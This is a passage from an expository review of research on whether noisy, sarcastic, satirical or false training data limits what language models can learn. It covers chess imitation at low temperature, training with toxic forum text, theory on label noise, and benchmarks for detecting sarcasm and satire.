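p<sub>i</sub>(τ) = p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/τ</sup>

Suppose 40% of players would find the best move in some position, and the rest would split evenly among three mistakes. A model that imitates them gives the best move a probability of 0.40 and each mistake 0.20. At a sampling temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 57%, and at 0.1 to 99.7%. Each move's probability is the share of players who would choose it, so always taking the most probable move is the same as holding a majority vote.

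Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model can outperform its best source only at low temperature. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator's expected score is the average of its sources' scores, which can't exceed the best of them. They assume that every source is equally likely to have produced any given example. If the model can infer from the context which sources are more reliable, it may be able to outperform them all without lowering the temperature.

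At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on the weakest players chose the best move in 29.6% of positions, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably because weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The researchers suggest that the model trained on the strongest group failed to improve because the players it learned from made less varied moves. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The researchers also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model has new ideas.

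The same method works on facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer.

When experts share misconceptions, the vote can fail. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still beat its sources if people write more about subjects they understand. For two experts, a and b, beating both requires that

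E[(r<sub>a</sub>(x) − r<sub>b</sub>(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers question x, and g is the probability that text about x comes from that expert. The expression is positive when experts who answer a question better also tend to write more of the text about it. This is plausible for pizza, which many competent cooks write about, but it fails for how many rocks to eat, which almost nobody except satirists discusses.

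Zhang and colleagues' chess results show that the quality of the sources doesn't set a fixed ceiling, but not that a more capable model would help, since all the models were the same size and the improvement came from the temperature. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models of different sizes on the same 16 million human games. The 8-layer model won 49.6% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, and the 16-layer model won 69.6%. The larger model learned more from the same text, although Karvonen didn't test whether better games would have helped even more.

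Karvonen also found that the models estimate how good the players are. A classifier using the larger model's internal activity distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights.

These estimates affect how well the model plays. When each game began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate fell to 16.7%. Karvonen then computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between games by strong and weak players. Adding this difference to the model's activity raised the win rate to 43.2%. In ordinary games, the same change raised it only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The random opening may have resembled the play of weak players, leading the model to continue in their style. The remaining gap between the two kinds of games may reflect unfamiliar or losing positions. A model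 can therefore have more ability than it displays, and making it larger may do little if the context still leads it to imitate a weak author.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Removing all bad text from pretraining could be a mistake if models need to recognise it in order to avoid producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They varied the proportion of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained models with 1 billion parameters on each mixture.

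The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of individual parts of each model. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the model trained on none. The 4chan-trained model also had more parts that detected toxicity especially well, which mattered more for later steps. The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so rare concepts overlap with unrelated ones. When a concept becomes more common in the training text, its representation overlaps less with others, and developers can suppress it with less damage to the rest of the model.

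The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained with 10% 4chan text, which gave the best results after steering. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxic output.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
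| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference labels | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic, as one would expect if data quality were the limit. After every treatment it was less toxic, although the advantage after ordinary fine-tuning was under two points. Weak steering raised its loss on ordinary text only slightly, from 2.62 to 2.65. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity score but raised the loss much more, to 3.23. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

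The experiment is good evidence against removing all toxic text, but it doesn't show that capability is the limit. Li and colleagues changed the data and kept the model size fixed, so in a sense they found a better dataset. Filtering also looks less harmful to the model in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Removing the most toxic 9% of one large collection reduced a model's ability to identify toxicity by about 1% and its tendency to produce toxic text by 18%.

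The result may also not extend to sarcasm and false claims. 4chan posts differ from cleaned web pages in vocabulary and tone, so a model has plenty of cues for telling them apart. A deadpan joke or a confident mistake, though, can have the same vocabulary and tone as good advice.

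## The case that the kind of error decides

On the third position, the limit on learning depends on whether the errors agree with one another, so neither data quality nor capability is the limit in general. The size of this effect can be calculated.

### How much error the right answer can survive

Suppose a question has K possible answers and a share r of the training examples gives a wrong one, picked at random. The right answer keeps a share of 1 − r, and each of the K − 1 wrong answers gets r/(K − 1). The right answer stays the most common as long as

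1 − r > r/(K − 1), or equivalently r < (K − 1)/K

If there are ten possible answers and errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong ones, the right answer stays the most common until 90% of the examples are wrong. With 60% wrong, the right answer still appears in 40% of the examples, and each wrong answer appears in less than 7%. But if that 60% all give the same wrong answer, it outnumbers the right one by 60 to 40.

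Most real errors fall in between. Let r be the share of all answers that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that give the most common wrong answer. The right answer is the most common one overall if r < 1/(1 + c). With ten possible answers and random errors, c is 1/9 and the limit is again 90%. If half of the people who get the question wrong make the same mistake, the limit is 67%, and if they all do, it is 50%.

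Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain neural networks can reach the first of these limits. As long as the share of random wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, the networks' error rate approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows, without any special treatment of the noise. When the researchers trained image classifiers on two standard ten-category collections, accuracy fell very slowly until about 90% of the labels were wrong. The limit dropped to 50% when every wrong label named the next category in the list.

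Deliberately misleading errors are worse still. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares them with random errors for questions with two possible answers. If labels flip at random at any rate below one half, many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy short of 100%. If an adversary picks which examples to corrupt and how, the lowest error rate that any algorithm can guarantee is roughly the corruption rate, so corrupting 10% of the examples can leave a permanent error rate of about 10%.

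### The price in data

Below the limit, noise still slows learning down. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out by how much for a learner that has a list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest examples. They imagine a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers, and whose luggage searches sometimes give the wrong result. Say a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers, and each search result is wrong with probability e. The rule then disagrees with the results at a rate of

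d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

The correct rule disagrees at a rate of e, because that is how often the results are wrong. The gap between the two rules is therefore d(1 − 2e), where clean results would have given a gap of d. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many. The sample needed grows as

1/(1 − 2e)²

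| Share of labels flipped | Gap that remains | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

These multiples come from general bounds, so they are a better guide to how fast the price rises than to its exact size.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) let the two kinds of mistake have different rates, ρ<sub>+</sub> for positive examples labelled negative and ρ<sub>−</sub> for the reverse. One term in their bound on the learner's error grows as 1/(1 − ρ<sub>+</sub> − ρ<sub>−</sub>). When both rates equal e, squaring this factor gives the same increase in the amount of data needed, 1/(1 − 2e)².

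They also showed that a developer who knows the error rates can correct for labels that are wrong more often in one direction. Suppose moderators mark 40% of sincere reviews as sarcastic and never make the opposite mistake. A classifier that follows their labels will call a review sarcastic whenever the true probability is above (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 17%. Penalising the two kinds of mistake differently during training moves the cutoff back to 50%. This is an exception to the claim that systematic errors persist regardless of the amount of data, although few developers could estimate how often web text is wrong in each direction.

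Capability still matters in this account. Angluin and Laird's result means that the examples contain enough information to identify the rule, but a learner also has to find it. They proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is NP-complete even for very simple sets of rules, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

### Where jokes, myths and missed points fall

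Common misconceptions are a clear case of systematic error. People who believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis all give the same wrong answer, so c is close to 1 and the myth wins once more than half of the answers contain it.

Sarcasm can be random or systematic. If a hundred forum users each make a different joke about cheese, a handful of sincere replies that agree will outnumber any single joke. Once users start repeating the glue joke, c rises and the joke has the same effect as a myth. Sarcastic praise in product reviews is systematic from the start if the only labels are "positive" and "negative", because every misread review gets the same wrong label.

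A repeated joke is easier to deal with than a myth if something marks it as a joke. Suppose 45 replies give correct advice and 55 repeat the glue joke, so the joke has the majority overall. If 40 of the jokes are in threads that a model recognises as joking, the correct advice leads by 45 to 15 in the other threads. But if all 55 are deadpan replies in serious threads, adding more threads of the same kind will leave the joke in the majority.

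Whether obtuse answers scatter or agree depends on the question. People who misread a clear question tend to do so in different ways, but a badly worded one can lead most people to the same misreading. Similarly, if the people who label preferences share a taste for confident replies, adding more labelers won't remove that bias.

### Image classifiers trained mostly on wrong labels

The best-known experiments on random error used images. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 89% of all the labels were wrong, just below the 90% expected if every label were random. Their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. With ten random labels per clean one, another network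 reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

The researchers then added 20 noisy labels per clean one and gradually concentrated them on particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level with purely random errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. This is consistent with the threshold, since the right label needs only a small lead when there is plenty of data.

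Their results also allow a check on how much more data is needed as label noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean examples when each came with ten randomly labeled ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total rose from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000, or 23 times as many. The right label's lead over each wrong label shrinks from 1/11 to 1/51 of the examples. If the data needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, the total should rise about 21 times.

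Irrelevant examples did less damage than mislabelled ones. Adding randomly labelled photographs from a different collection, CIFAR-100, caused about half the drop in accuracy that mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs did, and adding images of pure static caused none. By analogy, an irrelevant reply to a question may do less harm than a wrong one.

Capability also helped, since the simplest network reached only 40% accuracy on MNIST with 100 random labels for each clean one. Rolnick and colleagues assumed that nobody had chosen the errors to do harm, and their noise depended on an image's category but not on the image itself.

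### Whether language models favour the truth

An image classifier outputs its best guess, so it benefits when the errors are split among many wrong answers. A language model that copies the frequencies in its training text benefits only if developers have it choose its most likely output, as with the chess models that played best at low temperature. It would be more useful if training itself led the model to give true answers a higher probability than their frequency in the text.

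In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested for this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

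When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and the three smaller models did not favor correct solutions over wrong ones. When the errors all followed one false rule, none of the models favored correct solutions. Their scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, falling below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable.

A more common test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution. The same 86-million-parameter model did far better on that test, preferring the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs with random errors. Most of this advantage arises because the errors are split among many different wrong solutions. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are correct and the rest are divided evenly among five wrong forms. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong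 one 10%, so it prefers the correct solution in every pair even though it has no bias towards the truth. Krestnikov confirmed this with very small models by varying the number of false rules.

| False rules in the training text | Correct solution beats one wrong solution | Correct solution's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
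| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

The middle column supports the third position, since splitting the errors over just two rules is enough to make the truth more probable than either wrong rule. But the last column shows that the truth gains no probability overall, so a model that samples from its full distribution will still give a wrong solution about as often as before.

The predictability of the error also affected larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the models could learn a pattern in the problem that determined which wrong solution appeared, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%. Regularities in bad text may therefore not help a model reject it, because they also make the text easier to learn.

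One result doesn't fit this pattern. A single consistent rule that made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct lost to the truth, which scored 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov offers no explanation backed by measurements. In these experiments, nothing else in the training text contradicted the false rules, whereas a real myth often conflicts with facts that a model has learned elsewhere. A capable model might use that conflict, which counting answers to one question at a time doesn't take into account.

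### Wrong answers, typing errors and bad grammar

Fine-tuning experiments test the same ideas on pretrained models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* covers three model families, three tasks and three kinds of noise. Its review-sorting task has only two labels, so all mislabeled reviews of one class get the same wrong label, and the damage should rise steeply as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%. This happened with the two smaller models, Qwen2 and GPT-2. Both scored 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped. With 30% flipped, Qwen2 scored 81.6% and GPT-2 scored 88.8%, and most of the loss they showed at 40% came after the 30% mark.

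In the other two tasks, the wrong answers were random. For questions about a passage, the researchers replaced the right answer with one from another training example, and for English-to-French translation they substituted an unrelated French sentence. The typing and grammar errors affected only the text the model reads, so the answers stayed correct. The table gives scores with 40% of the examples corrupted. The two tasks use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a task.

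| Task and model | Clean | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

The translation results fit the theory well. Qwen2 and Llama-2 lost only about two points when 40% of their examples had an unrelated translation, and GPT-2 could hardly translate to begin with. The question-answering results fit less well, because Qwen2 lost 18 points to random wrong answers. The substituted answers would usually not have appeared in the passage, so they may have taught the models to stop relying on it, which would be a systematic error about the task. Single cells in this table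 don't deserve much weight, since GPT-2 did much better with typing errors than with clean text, and Llama-2 scored only 52.2 on questions with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%.

A more direct comparison holds the task and the error rate fixed and changes only which wrong labels replace the right ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) does this with a model of about 395 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,818 examples. The model reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as which department should handle a complaint. In some runs, Khan and Misri replaced labels with a random wrong option. In another, they always used the wrong option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. They also used the same labels to train a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences.

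| Labels replaced | Change in accuracy, fine-tuned model | Change in accuracy, simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | −3.4 points | −6.9 points |
| 40%, random | −8.7 points | −19.5 points |
| 20%, most confusable option | −7.4 points | −10.1 points |

Confusable errors, which agree with one another, did about twice as much damage to the fine-tuned model as random errors at the same rate. With 20% random errors, the full training set worked about as well as 39% as many clean examples. With 20% confusable errors, the figure was about 16%. Correct labels were still the majority in both cases, so in theory enough data would remove either loss. The formula for two answers predicts that a 20% error rate requires 2.8 times as much data, but the measured requirement for confusable errors was about 6 times as much.

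The more capable model roughly halved the loss from random errors but cut the loss from confusable ones by only about a quarter. We would expect this if capability helps mainly with errors that don't agree with each other. The evidence is thin, though, because each condition had only one fine-tuning run. The confusable errors were also both concentrated and plausible, and Khan and Misri had no run that separated these properties.

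### Mistakes that real annotators make

How much of this carries over to human text depends on how random human mistakes are. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) studied this in *NoiseBench*, using a task where a model marks the names of people, organisations and places in news stories. They collected six sets of flawed labels for the same sentences, from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model. For each set, they made a simulated version with random mistakes that confused one category with another at the same rates as the real labels.

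Real mistakes were harder to learn from than simulated ones, with an average score of 74.4 against 76.9. The gap was wider for expert labels. Only 5.5% of them were wrong, yet they lowered the model's score from 94.0 to 89.8, while simulated errors at a similar rate lowered it only to 93.7. But one set of labels, produced by simple automatic rules, did less harm than its simulated counterpart.

Real mistakes do more damage than simulated ones, probably because they are more plausible. A person may label "Swiss" as a place, and others will make the same mistake with similar words, so the model can learn it. The simulation labelled "Grand Prix" as a place, which teaches the model nothing it can apply elsewhere.

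The crowd workers' labels allow a direct test of whether majority votes overrule correct answers. Majority voting left an error rate of 36.6%. When the researchers took the correct label whenever at least one worker had given it, the rate fell to 15.3%. In many cases, then, at least one worker had the right answer but was outvoted, most often because the others had missed the name altogether.

Khan and Misri found weaker evidence of the same pattern among machine labellers. When a second language model disagreed with their labels on a choice between options, it picked the most confusable option in 16 of 33 cases, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Neither experiment measures how much of the error on the open web is systematic, which is the figure most needed to test the third position.

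If real errors do tend to agree with each other, deleting them should help even when nothing replaces them, and in *NoiseBench* it did. Training only on the sentences with fully correct labels raised the average score on the six flawed sets from 74.4 to 84.7, despite the smaller training set. The best of six methods designed to tolerate noise reached only 76.0. However, identifying the correct sentences required a clean copy of the labels, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the flawed set.

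### Where outvoting breaks down

The threshold assumes that a model learns the most common answer to each kind of question. But a large network can also memorise individual examples, including wrong ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained their models for 100 passes through the data, and by the end every model had fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly. With simulated errors, the models learned the general pattern first and memorised the errors later, so stopping early would avoid some of the damage. With real errors, they began fitting the errors at once. Even stopping at the ideal moment, which the researchers chose using the test answers, raised the average score by less than a point.

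The error rate can also differ from one example to another, and then a low average doesn't ensure that a learner will find the correct rule. Angluin and Laird give a case with two types of item, a and b, which both belong to some category. Type a makes up 10% of the examples and has the wrong label 60% of the time. Type b makes up the other 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels overall, which is under the limit, but the false rule that only b belongs disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that follows the labels will choose the false rule, and more examples will make that choice more certain.

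Sarcasm produces labelling errors that are concentrated in one kind of text. Annotators who take every review literally will label the ordinary ones correctly and the sarcastic ones wrongly. The error rate could then be 3% overall but near 100% on sarcastic reviews, and adding correctly labelled ordinary reviews would not fix the sarcastic ones. Some fine-tuning experiments have also found that training on wrong answers about one topic can change a model's behaviour on another, which counting answers question by question does not account for.

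The calculations also assume that errors are independent. But people copy text from one web page to another, so a thousand pages with the same wrong date may all repeat one mistake. A random error then counts a thousand times. Developers who remove duplicate text partly restore the independence that lets errors cancel.

Rare facts are the hardest case because there may be too few correct statements to outnumber the wrong ones. For a question with two possible answers, if each statement independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, five statements are enough for the majority to be right 99% of the time. At 30% it takes 31, and at 40% about 130. Rolnick and colleagues saw a similar effect with images, where a network needed a minimum number of clean examples before it learned much, and that number rose with the noise.

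Facts with many possible wrong values need less support. Random slips in an obscure person's date of birth will rarely produce the same wrong date twice, so two matching statements are usually enough to identify the right date. If the date is stated only once, there is nothing to check it against.

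## How well models recognise sarcasm, satire and falsehood

A popular joke or myth can appear more often than the right answer. A model that can recognise a reply as sarcastic or false from its content and context could in principle discount that reply, however often people repeat it. But this ability may not protect the model during training. How well models recognise such text depends on the language, the kind of joke and how researchers built the test.

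### Why sarcasm is hard to read

Sarcastic remarks often use words that a sincere speaker could have used. One Twitter user thanked an author for being so entertaining at a book signing, and added that they had made their flight and so had plenty of time to read. When Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked for an explanation in *iSarcasm*, the user said that the author had accused them at the signing of lying about having a flight to catch. No reader could work that out from the tweet, however good they were at reading tone.

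A writer's earlier posts can sometimes reveal sarcasm that the text alone does not, but they are often unavailable. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) could retrieve both the tweet and its author's earlier posts for only 701 of the 3,200 tweets on its initial list.

Other cues depend on shared culture. In a test item from *VakyArth* (2026), which covers Indian languages, a character arrives late and an aunt remarks in Punjabi that the VIP has come, so the programme can start. All five models tested interpreted this as a warm welcome. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigerian public debate, switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself mark a remark as sarcastic. In speech, the cue may be a flat voice or rolled eyes, which a transcript does not record.

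### How tests get their labels

To score a model, researchers must first decide which texts are sarcastic. The easiest method is to trust hashtags such as #sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy checked this on 1,832 tweets that readers had judged with the hashtags removed. The readers called 58% of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic. People also rarely tag their sarcasm, so trusting hashtags often means labelling sarcastic tweets as non-sarcastic. None of the tweets in *iSarcasm* had any of the usual hashtags.

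For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each user supplied one sarcastic tweet, with an explanation of it, and three sincere ones. For the test set, Oprea and Magdy also had three readers judge each tweet and took the majority view.

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant it sincerely | 50 | 322 |

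Recall is the share of sarcastic tweets that the readers found, 61 out of 87, or 70%. Precision is the share of tweets they called sarcastic that really were, 61 out of 111, or 55%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives the readers a score of 0.62. A model with the same score on this test is therefore as good as a panel of three people at working out what the authors meant.

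F1 also depends on what share of the test is sarcastic. Only 19% of these tweets were. If half had been sarcastic and the readers had made each kind of mistake at the same rate as they did here, their precision would have been 84% and their F1 score 0.76.

Some datasets rate sarcasm on a scale rather than labelling it yes or no. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) has six-point ratings from both the texts' writers and other people, so a researcher who wants two categories has to choose a cut-off.

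Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, fine-tuned small classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six to measure how far results carry over. When trained and tested on the same dataset, one classifier, RoBERTa, scored 0.78 on *iSarcasm* and 0.70 on a set of tweets that linguistics students had labelled. When trained on one of these two datasets and tested on the other, it scored 0.43 and 0.55. But it scored between 0.70 and 0.79 when trained and tested on different datasets from a group of three that covered different kinds of sarcasm but shared a platform and a group of annotators. Much of what a classifier learns seems to be specific to where the text came from and who labelled it.

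### Written sarcasm in English

The highest recent scores come from ContentBench, a benchmark from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026). It tests whether cheap models can do the sorting that social scientists pay people to do. Models must classify each of 1,000 short posts about academic papers as sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, a neutral question or a description of procedure. One sarcastic post praises a weak correlation as robust, provided that participant 12 remains in the sample. Only 12 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm, and the rest labelled the post genuine praise.

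Half of the posts form a "hard sarcasm" set. Sixteen models each recognised more than 94% of these, and five recognised all. Haman ran the tests in September 2025 and left out the most expensive models, so current frontier models would probably do at least as well. Small models often recognised almost none. The table shows recall on the hard set for three groups of related models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

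| Models | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.0% (4) | 53.4% (12) | 96.6% (27) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 4.2% (3) | 53.4% (8) | 92.8% (70) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.0% (7) | – | 95.0% (72) |

This is good evidence that capability matters for recognition, although size isn't the only factor. One version of Mistral 7B scored 70%, while the slightly larger Ministral 8B, from the same developer, scored 2.2%.

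The hard set contains only sarcastic posts, so a model could score 100% on it by calling every post sarcastic. The best models weren't doing that, since they also did well on the other 500 posts, which are spread evenly over the five categories.

How Haman made the posts is a bigger reason for caution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts and then labelled them along with Claude Opus 4.1, and Haman kept only those on which all three agreed. For the hard set, Haman also discarded any post that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, labelled correctly. Even the hard set is therefore easy for the three strong models that labelled it. Haman personally checked all 1,000 labels, but no panel of readers labelled the posts independently. Six of the ten best models were Google's, and they may have had an advantage because a related model wrote half the posts.

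The sarcasm also follows a formula. The instructions to the writing models described it as exaggerated praise for weak data, so a model that has learned to notice small effects and borderline statistics can find most of it. Those cues are absent from the glue reply, which contains no praise or data.

Models do worse when they have to identify the type of sarcasm. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorted lines from television dialogue into seven types, such as deadpan, polite and self-deprecating. The best macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged across categories) was 0.37, against 0.67 for a human annotator. When uncertain, models tended to label lines "deadpan" or "not sarcastic". The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

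### Mixed languages and speech

Scores are also lower outside standard written English. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) tested four open models on news headlines in English and in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Half the headlines were sarcastic, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.8% | 49.5% |
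| Mistral | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| Phi-4 | 69.5% | 60.4% |

Majumder and Sen also trained DistilBERT, a far smaller model, on about 19,000 English headlines. It scored 57% on Hinglish headlines. Fine-tuning it on another 2,342 Hinglish headlines raised this to 84%, while the same number of English headlines raised it to only 64%. This favours the view that data quality is the limit, since a modest amount of Hinglish text achieved more than a larger model did.

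But the comparison favours DistilBERT. All the sarcastic headlines came from the satirical site The Onion and all the sincere ones from HuffPost, so a model trained on them could do well by learning each outlet's style. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the headlines into Hinglish, and annotators found 15% of a sample of translations unsatisfactory. None of the four larger models was a frontier model.

Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. In *VakyArth*, Gemma-4-31B was given Hindi remarks with an implied meaning. It picked the right interpretation from a list 91% of the time, but was right only 30% of the time when it had to judge whether a given conclusion followed from the remark.

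Most research on spoken sarcasm is about English. Only seven of the 40 studies reviewed in *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025) covered other languages. Two datasets, one of English sitcom clips and one of Chinese stand-up comedy, allow a comparison between the two languages. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) both tested models that accept sound as well as text. The scores are macro-F1, in percent.

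| System | Source | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, no training on the task | *SarcasmReasoner* | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, no training on the task | Li and colleagues | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, fine-tuned | Li and colleagues | 70.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, no training on the task | *SarcasmReasoner* | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Best conventional classifier | *SarcasmReasoner* | 70.1 | 73.7 |

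The first two rows describe the same model on the same two datasets, yet the English scores differ by almost eight points, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. The effect of fine-tuning on the Chinese clips is much larger. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did better than a model about four times its size that had not been fine-tuned.

Hearing the speaker can help a model detect sarcasm, but it can also cause false alarms. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, gave Qwen3-Omni transcripts of the English clips, first alone and then with the sound. With sound, the model missed sarcasm in fewer clips (a drop of 7.5% of all clips), but it wrongly called another 9.8% of all clips sarcastic. These false alarms tended to have a raised pitch and irregular pauses, which fit a stereotype of an expressive voice. The sarcastic lines in the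 sitcoms had a lower pitch than the sincere ones.

Chen and colleagues then changed only the pitch and pauses in recordings of sincere speech that the models had classified correctly. In the worst case, the models labelled 60% of the altered recordings sarcastic. The same alterations also caused Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a model from a different developer, to misclassify sincere speech as sarcastic.

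### Explaining satirical news

A model may recognise that an article is satire without identifying which parts are true. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested this with 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. The prompts stated that the article was satirical and allowed web searches. Each model had to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind the joke and then explain how the satire worked.

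Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 1 to 5. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 1.7 to 2.3 for naming the real target, and roughly half of their answers got the lowest score. The models often repeated the articles' inventions as fact. When a Betoota article joked that Canada was a struggling outsider at the Winter Olympics, one model correctly named the Canadian skier who had won gold but still described the country as an underdog. In another case, a model gave a fictional girlfriend 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment.

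GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model earlier in 2026, averaged about 4.5 for naming the target on 100 Betoota articles. It mostly answered without searching, so the gap between it and the small models probably comes from what the models already knew and how well they used it. Prompting the small models to work through the surface story, the writer's real belief and the difference between the two raised their explanation scores, but did little to help them find the real target.

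Gupta and colleagues also tried marking the false parts of articles. A 7-billion-parameter model labelled each sentence "REAL" or "EXAGGERATED", and the models being tested then read the labelled article. Scores for naming the target fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.235 points. Explanation scores rose slightly with a plain prompt, by an average of 0.13 points, and hardly changed with the structured prompt.

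The likely reason is that an exaggerated sentence can contain the only reference to the real event, and the label discouraged models from using that sentence. Some labels were probably also wrong, because a small model wrote them. The result suggests that cleaning satirical text sentence by sentence is risky, because the true and false parts may be in the same sentence.

These scores depend on a single grader, which had no verified account of the events behind each article. As a check, three members of the research team rated 50 answers. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer had found the target, but poorly on how good the explanation was.

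### False statements and wrong labels

Recognising sarcasm does not help a model reject sincere mistakes, such as the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model can reject these only if it has learned elsewhere that they are false.

Judging by their TruthfulQA scores, strong models are good at recognising falsehoods when they only have to choose between a familiar myth and the truth. Finding a false sentence on an ordinary page is harder because the model has no warning that the page contains one. In the satire experiment, which is closer to this situation, small models repeated invented claims even after being told in the prompt that the article was satirical.

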